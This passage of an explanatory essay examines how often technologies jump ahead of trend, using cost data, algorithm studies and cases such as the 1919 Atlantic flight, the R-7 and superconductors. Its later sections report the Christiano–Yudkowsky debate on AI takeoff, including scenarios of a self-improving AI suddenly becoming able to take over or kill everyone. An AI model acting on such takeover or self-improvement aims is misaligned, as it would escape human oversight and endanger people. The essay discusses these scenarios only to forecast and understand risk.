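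Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. The average time from the first mention of a technology to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.001 jumps a year. This matches the AI Impacts figure, but he thought it was misleading because people had been thinking about things like flight for so long. He then left out printing and started each count in 1750, or later if the technology began later. This reduced the average to 88 years, which implies a yearly chance of about 1 percent. That estimate applies only to technologies that ever have a jump. If about 10 percent of technologies ever have a large robust one, the chance for a technology chosen at random is again about 0.1 percent a year.

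For artificial intelligence, he raised the 10 percent to about 30 percent, partly because of GPT-3, but said he had not derived this figure in a principled way.

Sempere's method depends heavily on his own judgement. He acknowledged that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments. One critic thought the whole distinction was almost useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables a researcher can find a smooth curve behind nearly anything. The critic preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere replied that he hadn't used hindsight to reclassify jumps as gradual. He counted radar as a jump even though engineers went through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. Under the stricter definition,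 radar may have been a change of rate instead.

The AI Impacts researcher also objected that the list mixed broad fields, such as robotics, with narrow entries, such as condoms. A field that contains 20 technologies, each with a 2 percent chance of a jump, has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one. Sempere checked whether this mattered by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. He had found big jumps in 24 percent of each group, but medium ones in 29 percent of the broad entries and only 10 percent of the narrow ones. The objection may therefore be right about medium jumps. Only about five broad entries and seven narrow ones had big jumps, so a real difference there could easily have gone unnoticed.

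### Costs that fall along noisy trends

Economists have approached the question differently, by testing how well they can forecast a technology's cost from its past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They modelled the logarithm of each cost like this:

change in a year = average yearly change + new surprise + 0.63 × last year's surprise

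Costs in this model fall exponentially on average but follow a random walk, so after a surprise the cost continues from its new level rather than returning to its old path. The 0.63 means that a surprise is usually followed by a smaller one in the same direction.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond picked dates in the past and forecast later costs using only the six years of data before each date. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew with the forecast's length about as the model predicted. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. They also found little evidence that extreme surprises were more common than the model assumed.

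Their estimates also show when ordinary noise can produce a jump. In this model, a jump's size in years is roughly one year's deviation from the average change, divided by the average yearly fall. The figures below are natural logarithms, so 0.10 is a change of about 10 percent.

| Technology | Average yearly fall | Typical deviation | Deviation needed for a ten-year jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
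| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 21 times the typical one |
| Milk in the United States | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 times |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 7 times |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 times |

If the deviations follow a bell curve, a deviation seven times the typical size practically never happens, but one 2.5 times the typical size happens about once in 160 years. A ten-year jump in the cost of solar panels would therefore need a special explanation, while one in the cost of aluminium could easily be noise.

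Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the exponential view to 1,757 areas of technology, which cover about 97 percent of American patents. Their estimated rates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical treatments for hair removal and wrinkles, to 228.8 percent, for one kind of network software. Over ten years, the slower rate gives a gain of about 21 percent and the faster one a gain of about 150,000-fold, so an advance in that software would have to be extraordinary to count as a jump. But Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from patterns of patent citations and gave each area a single constant rate, so their results can't show whether any area had a jump.

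Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, concluded that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. They argued that the dramatic examples in earlier studies came from fast-moving fields, where researchers could easily have missed the steps in between. This warning is fair for cases like the early cotton gins but seems too strong for nuclear weapons. Historians are unlikely to have overlooked an explosive from before 1945 that was hundreds of times as powerful as TNT.

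### Products that improve in steps

Product performance often follows a less regular path than Farmer and Lafond found for costs. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested a model called Step And Wait on 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 years of data in total. In this model, performance stays flat for a while and then rises in a step. It predicted performance better than smooth alternatives such as Moore's law and several S-shaped curves. Technologies with long waits between steps tended to have larger steps. When more technologies competed in a market, steps were smaller and waits longer.

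Irregular steps like these are not necessarily jumps, because a step that only makes up for the wait before it has a jump size of zero. Suppose a product improves by 40 percent every four years and not at all in between. A step after a four-year wait would have to bring 14 years' worth of progress, an improvement of about 225 percent, to count as a moderate jump.

Algorithms, the step-by-step methods that computer programs follow, improve even less regularly. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked at 113 problems that textbook authors considered important, such as sorting a list. They measured how many steps each algorithm needs in the worst case as the problem grows, counting only methods that guarantee an exact answer. For around half of the problems, the best method had hardly improved. For 14 percent, it had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year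 on average, typically because the number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem in the first method but not in a later one.

Hardware got faster fairly smoothly over the same decades, while algorithms improved in large but infrequent jumps. The size of a jump also depends on how much data there is. For example, a new method that reduces the work for *n* items from *n*² steps to *n* × log₂ *n* gives a larger speedup as *n* grows.

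| Number of items | Steps before | Steps after | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | About 20 million | 50,000-fold |

This is why the results vary so much with the size of the problem. With 1,000 items, algorithms brought faster progress than hardware on only 18 percent of the problems, but with a billion items, they did so on 43 percent.

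A theoretical improvement may make no difference in practice. For example, some methods for multiplying large grids of numbers need fewer steps in theory, but have so much fixed overhead that apparently nobody has implemented them. Sherry and Thompson checked the fixed overhead for 65 percent of the problems and found that such cases were exceptions.

These leaps are hard to express as years of earlier progress. On average, a problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, which is usually too few to establish a trend. A rate of 1,000 percent a year may be one enormous leap averaged over decades with no other improvements.

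### Whether breakthroughs are becoming rarer

Sherry and Thompson found that progress on these algorithms had slowed since the 1970s. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a much broader decline, based on 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They considered a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on:

disruptiveness = (papers citing only it − papers citing both it and its sources) ÷ all papers citing it or its sources

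Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its sources, and two cite only its sources. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average score fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and four colleagues argued that gaps in the databases caused the decline. If a database lists no sources for a paper, later papers can't appear to cite those sources, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as another paper cites it. Such gaps are more common among older papers.

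A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the true average score stays at 0.02, but 10 percent of early papers and 1 percent of recent ones have no listed sources. The measured average would fall from about 0.118 to 0.030, a drop of 75 percent. Park and his colleagues replied that a decline remains when they leave these papers out, and the dispute is not settled.

Even a real decline in this score would not mean that jumps in performance were becoming rarer, since a paper can change what later authors cite without setting a record. There is little direct evidence on whether jumps are becoming rarer. Grace found that seven of the nine events behind robust jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960. If each event had been equally likely to happen before or after that date, at least seven of the nine would fall in the earlier period about one time in eleven.

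### How the results fit together

Large jumps are rare, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the smooth cost trends and the list of dramatic events. Farmer and Lafond's 53 series contain about 1,000 years of data in total. At a rate of 0.001 large robust jumps a year, we would expect about one in the whole dataset, with a 37 percent chance of none. We would expect 0.8 in the 804 years of data that Sood and colleagues used. Neither dataset is large enough to distinguish that rate from zero.

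The studies also measured different things. A company can make the same model for slightly less each year, then replace it with a much better one, so its costs fall smoothly while performance rises in steps. Farmer and Lafond's data also begin only once a product has a cost to record, so a series on the price of transatlantic telegrams would start after the cable opened and miss the change from steamships.

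A broad measure can also hide jumps that a narrow one would show. If each of a field's 100 technologies has large jumps at a rate of 0.001 a year, the field has one about every ten years. But if the field's performance is the average of all 100, and they start out equal, doubling one raises the average by only 1 percent. Someone tracking the average might not notice a jump that could put a company making the old version out of business.

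## Why jumps happen

The ten events behind the large robust jumps had several causes. In some, steady progress on one quantity made no difference until another quantity passed a minimum. In others, researchers found new physics, or someone paid for something that nobody had wanted before. The cause matters for forecasting because people could have predicted some of these jumps years ahead but had almost no chance of predicting others.

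### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. The Blue Riband record for the fastest passenger liner rose from 14 knots in 1858 to about 26 knots (30 miles per hour) in 1909. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts this jump at 352 years. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The liners' record had risen by about 0.27 miles per hour a year since 1858. The plane was about 90 miles per hour faster than a record that was ten years old:

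90 ÷ 0.27 − 10 ≈ 320 years

On an exponential trend through the same ship speeds, the jump is just over 100 years.

Planes had become faster gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Before then, the airspeed record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year, so a gain of 90 miles per hour was worth less than six years of progress. But a plane's speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 covered 852 feet. To reach 1,600 miles by 1919, range had to double about every 14 months.

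Grace points out that the Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which liners matched in 1909. With enough range it would have beaten the ships' trend by only six years. The jump became large because planes were getting faster much more quickly than ships while their range was still too short. Going from 30 to 120 miles per hour in 16 years is a gain of 5.6 miles per hour a year. Each year's delay in reaching the necessary range therefore added about 20 years to the eventual jump:

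5.6 ÷ 0.27 − 1 ≈ 20 years

The table shows how large the jump would have been if planes had gained the range earlier, assuming that their speed rose steadily.

| Year of the first crossing | Plane's speed in miles per hour | Size of the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1903 | 30 | 6 years |
| 1907 | 53 | 85 years |
| 1911 | 75 | 160 years |
| 1915 | 98 | 240 years |
| 1919 | 120 | 320 years |

Someone who followed both the speed and range of planes could have forecast this jump, and people did expect a crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for one before the First World War, and several crews were ready to try for it as soon as the war ended.

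Ordinary travel changed much more slowly than the record. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, the first regular services with pressurised planes began in 1945, with two stops and about 11 hours in the air. The same site's *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* gives 16 to 17 hours for the early piston planes, probably because it includes the stops. That is no shorter than Alcock and Brown's flight. Jets cut the crossing to seven hours in 1958, and liners became obsolete only in the 1960s.

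### The first intercontinental missile

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Grace estimates that early ICBMs flew at around 11,000 miles per hour, which cut the shortest time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown ball, so it can only go far if it is moving very fast when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a launch at 45 degrees needs the least speed, and the missile then crosses the ground at:

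speed over the ground = √(*g* × distance ÷ 2)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. For 1,600 miles the formula gives about 6,900 knots. A steeper launch would make the missile cross the ocean more slowly but would need an even more powerful rocket, so engineers had no reason to start with a steeper launch.

Nobody knows exactly how fast the first of these missiles were. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that they averaged at least 5,000 knots and probably about 10,000. It calculates that the jump would have been smaller than 100 years only at speeds below 2,314 knots. A straight line through AI Impacts' figures gives a jump of about 340 years at 6,900 knots, so even the slowest missile that engineers were likely to build would have been much faster than planes.

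The size of this jump was predictable long before 1957. In 1944 Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 200 miles, for which the formula gives roughly 2,400 knots. Crossing the Atlantic meant going eight times as far, which takes √8, or about 2.8, times the speed. Anyone who expected rockets to keep improving could have calculated in 1945 that the first one to cross the ocean would be more than ten times as fast as any plane. The date was much harder to predict. The jump also depended on planes improving more slowly than rockets, since there would have been no jump if a plane could already fly at 7,000 knots.

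AI Impacts considers a similar argument about AI. A computer has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time driverless cars are safe enough to be common, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might suddenly improve. AI Impacts replies that people can usually adopt the useful part first. Drivers already let computers choose the route, so driverless cars won't bring a jump in navigation. That reply doesn't apply to transatlantic flight, because a plane with half the necessary range can't carry anyone across.

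### High-temperature superconductors

The first known superconductor was mercury, which loses its electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Researchers discovered this in 1911 and spent the next 75 years finding materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures.

In 1957 three physicists explained how superconductors work. Vibrations in the surrounding atoms help electrons form pairs, which can move through the material without resistance until heat breaks them up. The theory won a Nobel Prize, and physicists took it to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin.

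In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin. This temperature was no higher than the trend predicted, since a rise of 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 would have brought the record to about 35. The surprise was the material, a compound containing oxygen, when earlier record-holders had been metals and alloys. The following year another group tried a related compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, and it worked above 90 kelvin:

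(90 − 30) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 145 years

AI Impacts' published figure of 140 years assumes a straight-line trend. On an exponential trend from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 30 kelvin in 1986, the same discovery is about 41 years early, which makes it a moderate jump.

The faster progress continued, and by 1988 the record temperature for superconductivity was about 125 kelvin, a further gain that would have taken 85 years at the old rate. The 1987 compound was also the first that could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed.

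Forecasters had little evidence for predicting this jump. The trend suggested that superconductors would work at up to about 35 kelvin in 1987, and the accepted theory suggested that even this might be impossible. The only useful warning came about a year before the jump, when the discovery of a ceramic superconductor in 1986 showed researchers that a large class of materials was worth testing.

New physics was also behind the atomic bomb, but few scientific advances of similar importance seem to have given people a new ability straight away. Grace looked at a list that includes about 70 such advances from the twentieth century, among them penicillin, for which she found no jump. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the idea that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would bring enormous progress in a single step. It argues that jumps are rare even though people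 have invented many simple things.

### The Paris Gun

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the largest gun of the war. Its shells rose about 25 miles, higher than anything people had sent up before.

Grace gives the previous record as about one mile, by another German gun, but balloons had already gone much higher. In 1862 one carried two Englishmen more than five miles up. If we take five miles as the record and start from zero in 1783, the year of the first manned balloon flights, altitude had risen by 0.063 miles a year. The shells were then about 260 years early:

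(25 − 5) ÷ 0.063 − 56 ≈ 260 years

This is reasonably close to AI Impacts' figure of 227 years.

The army wanted distance rather than height. At 45 degrees a shell rises to a quarter of its range, so to hit a target 75 miles away the gun had to send its shells about 19 miles up, or more if it fired at a steeper angle. The gun was meant to frighten Parisians, and apart from its range it was a poor weapon in most ways. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city.

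Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun years earlier but had no reason to. If so, engineers could have far exceeded the earlier altitude record, which reflected what people wanted to do. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have needed to know what the German high command would pay for.

The pyramids are an even clearer example. The tallest structures took about seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. The Egyptians then built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, although people were still able to pile up stone. Korzekwa concludes that the height of buildings has tracked technology very poorly.

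The jump in bridge span length with the George Washington Bridge in 1931 probably had more than one cause. The bridge connects New York City with New Jersey and was the world's busiest road bridge as of 2016, so a very long span there was worth a lot of money. Its designers also used a new theory of suspension bridges, which let them make the deck much thinner than usual.

### Sudden spending and neglected ideas

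Suppose a field has been spending $10 million a year, and a newcomer spends $1 billion in two years. If each dollar buys as much progress as before, the newcomer makes 100 years of progress in two years, a jump of 98 years. Later dollars usually buy less than earlier ones, so the real jump would be smaller. In a field that already spends $1 billion a year, the same money would buy only one extra year of progress.

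Money produces gradual progress rather than a jump when it pays for many small improvements one after another. The Human Genome Project's growing budget paid for a steady rise in output. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, made no progress on the usual measures of explosives until it had enough material for a bomb.

Neglected ideas can also cause jumps, as Gallager's forgotten codes suggest, but only if the rest of the field makes little progress in the meantime. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but thought it was suitable only for surface infections. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began developing it as an injectable drug about ten years later. Grace's team expected to find that penicillin had caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis, but it had not. Doctors already had a drug that worked nearly as well, though it was horrible to take, and American deaths from syphilis fell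 fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely available.

### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa noticed four things that tend to happen around major inventions. They affect how much warning people get and how useful an invention is at first, but they don't cause jumps. He had not checked them rigorously, and most of his examples came from AI Impacts' search for jumps.

The first version of a technology is usually terrible, though the atomic bomb was arguably an exception. People who want to be first concentrate on the one quality they need and sacrifice others. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber that carried fuel instead of bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were trying to make more practical designs, which were harder to get right.

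One critic asked what counts as the first version. People in antiquity built steam-powered toys, Thomas Savery sold a steam pump in 1698, and steam engines could not usefully move vehicles until about 1800. Anyone looking for a terrible first version can usually find one by going back far enough. But a bad first version does not prevent a jump. The 1858 telegraph cable, the Paris Gun and the 1919 plane had little practical value, yet they were centuries ahead on the one quality their builders cared about or needed.

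Progress often speeds up after an invention because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Within ten years of the first atomic bombs, the United States had artillery shells with a yield of 15,000 tons of TNT and bombs with a yield of millions of tons. Grace reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial lights rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. But the amount of calculation a dollar could buy grew at about the same rate before and after 1959, when engineers invented the kind of transistor that made modern computer chips possible.

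Major inventions also tend to follow a period of fast progress. About 15 to 20 years before the laser, scientists on the Manhattan Project made flashes brighter than any lamp by setting off explosives in argon gas. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but it had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, and it kept growing at the same pace afterwards. Korzekwa often found that an apparent jump shrank or disappeared once he accounted for such earlier progress. He also suggests that the whole pattern may arise simply because technology in general sped up between about 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention from those years follows a period of record progress.

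Finally, experts tend to disagree about what will work until someone succeeds. Fleming, for example, had doubts about injecting penicillin, but the crews preparing to fly the Atlantic apparently had no major disagreements. Korzekwa distinguished this uncertainty from plain confusion, and thought that inventions came from people who at least knew what they didn't know. But he admitted that early flight may not fit, because in 1903 people were still arguing about how birds soar. Disagreement is a poor warning sign of a jump, because experts also disagree about many ideas that never work.

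### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradualism

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo as part of a larger debate over whether AI will change the world gradually. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 percent that was normal when the two men debated in 2021. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay roughly normal until an AI suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone.

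Christiano's case rests on four premises.

1. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so somebody makes it first.
2. If the thing is valuable, many people are already working on it and have used up the easy gains.
3. The slightly worse version has nearly as much effect, so the world changes by degrees.
4. Advanced AI will be valuable enough to attract a huge industry before anyone builds a system that could take over.

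History mostly supports the claim that worse versions of a technology come before the one that causes a jump. Planes flew for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic, and there were underwater telegraph cables before the first transatlantic one in 1858. Yudkowsky accepts that something slightly worse nearly always exists, but he thinks the worse version may have almost no effect. He compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001.

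Christiano replies that a system just past such a threshold would improve itself slowly. If some AI could transform itself in a day, people would already have built one that could do it in a month. The first nuclear reactor fits his description. It was barely above the threshold, and its output doubled about every two minutes, whereas a bomb finishes in about a millionth of a second. The reactor also first ran two and a half years before the first bomb exploded. But the project was secret, so only people already working on the bomb got this warning.

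The evidence on whether crowded fields have fewer jumps is mixed. Computer chess and DNA sequencing had many competitors and no jumps equal to ten years of progress. Go had attracted little money before DeepMind arrived, so AlphaGo's large gain fits Christiano's view. Turbo codes are harder for him to explain, since specialists had been trying to approach Shannon's limit for 45 years when two outsiders overtook them.

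The Atlantic crossing record is a good test because shipping companies badly wanted it. AI Impacts notes that crossing speed seems to have received particular attention while liners competed for the Blue Riband. The companies made small gains for about eighty years, as Christiano would predict, and then a plane crossed four times as fast. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that progress often comes from work that is close to a crowded field but that few people are paying attention to. Very little of the large amount of money that went into transport in 1903 went to the Wright brothers.

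Christiano's answer to this example is that few people were working on planes because early planes were worth so little, and that planes became important only after a large industry had improved them. The first regular services with pressurised planes began 26 years after Alcock and Brown's flight, which supports his view.

Yudkowsky's emphasis on small groups does not fit the list of large robust jumps very well. Only the 1919 flight and the superconductor clearly came from small teams. Governments or large companies paid for most of the others.

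Yudkowsky also borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that the world contains many "secrets", valuable facts that people could discover but hardly anyone knows. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the discussion later, worried that many new companies have a plausible story about how a secret will let them transform an industry. If 100 such companies each had a 5 percent chance, at least one would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Karnofsky thought Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and that none had come close to achieving them, though some had made money.

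The evidence favours Yudkowsky's view that effects need not follow the measured curve, but they can be either more sudden or more gradual than the curve. GPT-3's loss lay on a smooth curve, which did not indicate that it would be able to add three-digit numbers. A sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic led to a slow change in how people travelled. Yudkowsky thinks that regulation delays the effects of new technology. In his example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. Useful AI might therefore have little effect on economic growth even if it existed for years before a dangerous system.

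Software spreads faster than planes because copies cost almost nothing. Copying can make an existing jump larger but is unlikely to create one. Some people give it as a separate reason to expect a jump, but AI Impacts replies that a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already has many copies. A better audio player can reach millions of computers in a week without causing a jump, because those computers already play music.

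Christiano's predictions about the industry have held up fairly well since the debate. He expected progress to become less jumpy as the field grew, and no model has come close to a ten-year jump on Epoch AI's index. He also expected AI to speed up AI research somewhat before speeding it up enormously, which fits METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

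Yudkowsky's view allows for all of this, since he expects the sudden jump only near the end. Christiano complained that this made Yudkowsky's view almost impossible to test in advance. They discussed a bet on whether the economy would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would count in Christiano's favor. They could not find an event that would clearly count in Yudkowsky's favor and happen early enough for him to collect.

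Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for sudden jumps comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet far less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, while AI companies are deliberately trying to make their systems useful. AI Impacts adds that language, which lets people share discoveries, may explain human success better than individual intelligence does. Human evolution is only one example, so it is hard to tell who is right.

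Two other participants disagreed about whether the history of inventions matters here. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the power of a new bomb depends on physics, and that you can't learn anything about it by studying the first steam engine and the first telescope. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, preferred to start with how often jumps happen, which he put at about 5 percent, and then adjust for what is known about the technology. He agreed that entirely new physics would be a good reason to raise the estimate, but he saw nothing comparable in AI.

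Shah's approach seems safer because calculations from theory have a mixed record. They gave the right answer for missiles and roughly the right one for the atomic bomb. For superconductors, accepted theory was less accurate than simply allowing for an occasional jump.

### Whether people can respond in time

Korzekwa also faced the objection that almost any event looks continuous on some metric. One critic joked that if an AI rapidly improved itself and took over the world, a surviving blogger would plot each version of the AI on a graph and point out that none was much better than the one before.

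The choice of metric can also produce a jump that nobody cares about. AI Impacts points out that the first plane was about 40 feet wide, although nobody had built flying machines one foot or ten feet wide first. Powered flight therefore began with a leap in width, but nobody cared about it. Using a metric that people already wanted to improve, such as Atlantic crossing speed, guards against both problems.

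Even a well-chosen metric can fail to measure what matters to the people affected. Suppose cases in an epidemic double every three days. They grow about a thousandfold in a month, but the size of the jump is zero because they follow an exponential curve exactly. A hospital that needs six months to add beds will still be overwhelmed. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was more than two thousand years ahead of its trend, but it did little harm to anyone except perhaps businesses that sold early news from ships.

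Asking whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond, as Sempere's critic preferred, avoids this problem. The answer depends on how long the change takes and how long a particular group needs to prepare. A four-year fall in sequencing costs gave laboratories time to buy new machines and retrain staff, but four years might be too short for a government that needs ten to write and enforce a law.

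Response times are hard to measure and differ from one group to another. They also depend on when people start preparing, so a forecast can matter more than the size of the jump. Governments had 13 years between the V-2 and the R-7 to prepare for missiles that could cross an ocean, but less than half an hour to respond once one was in the air.
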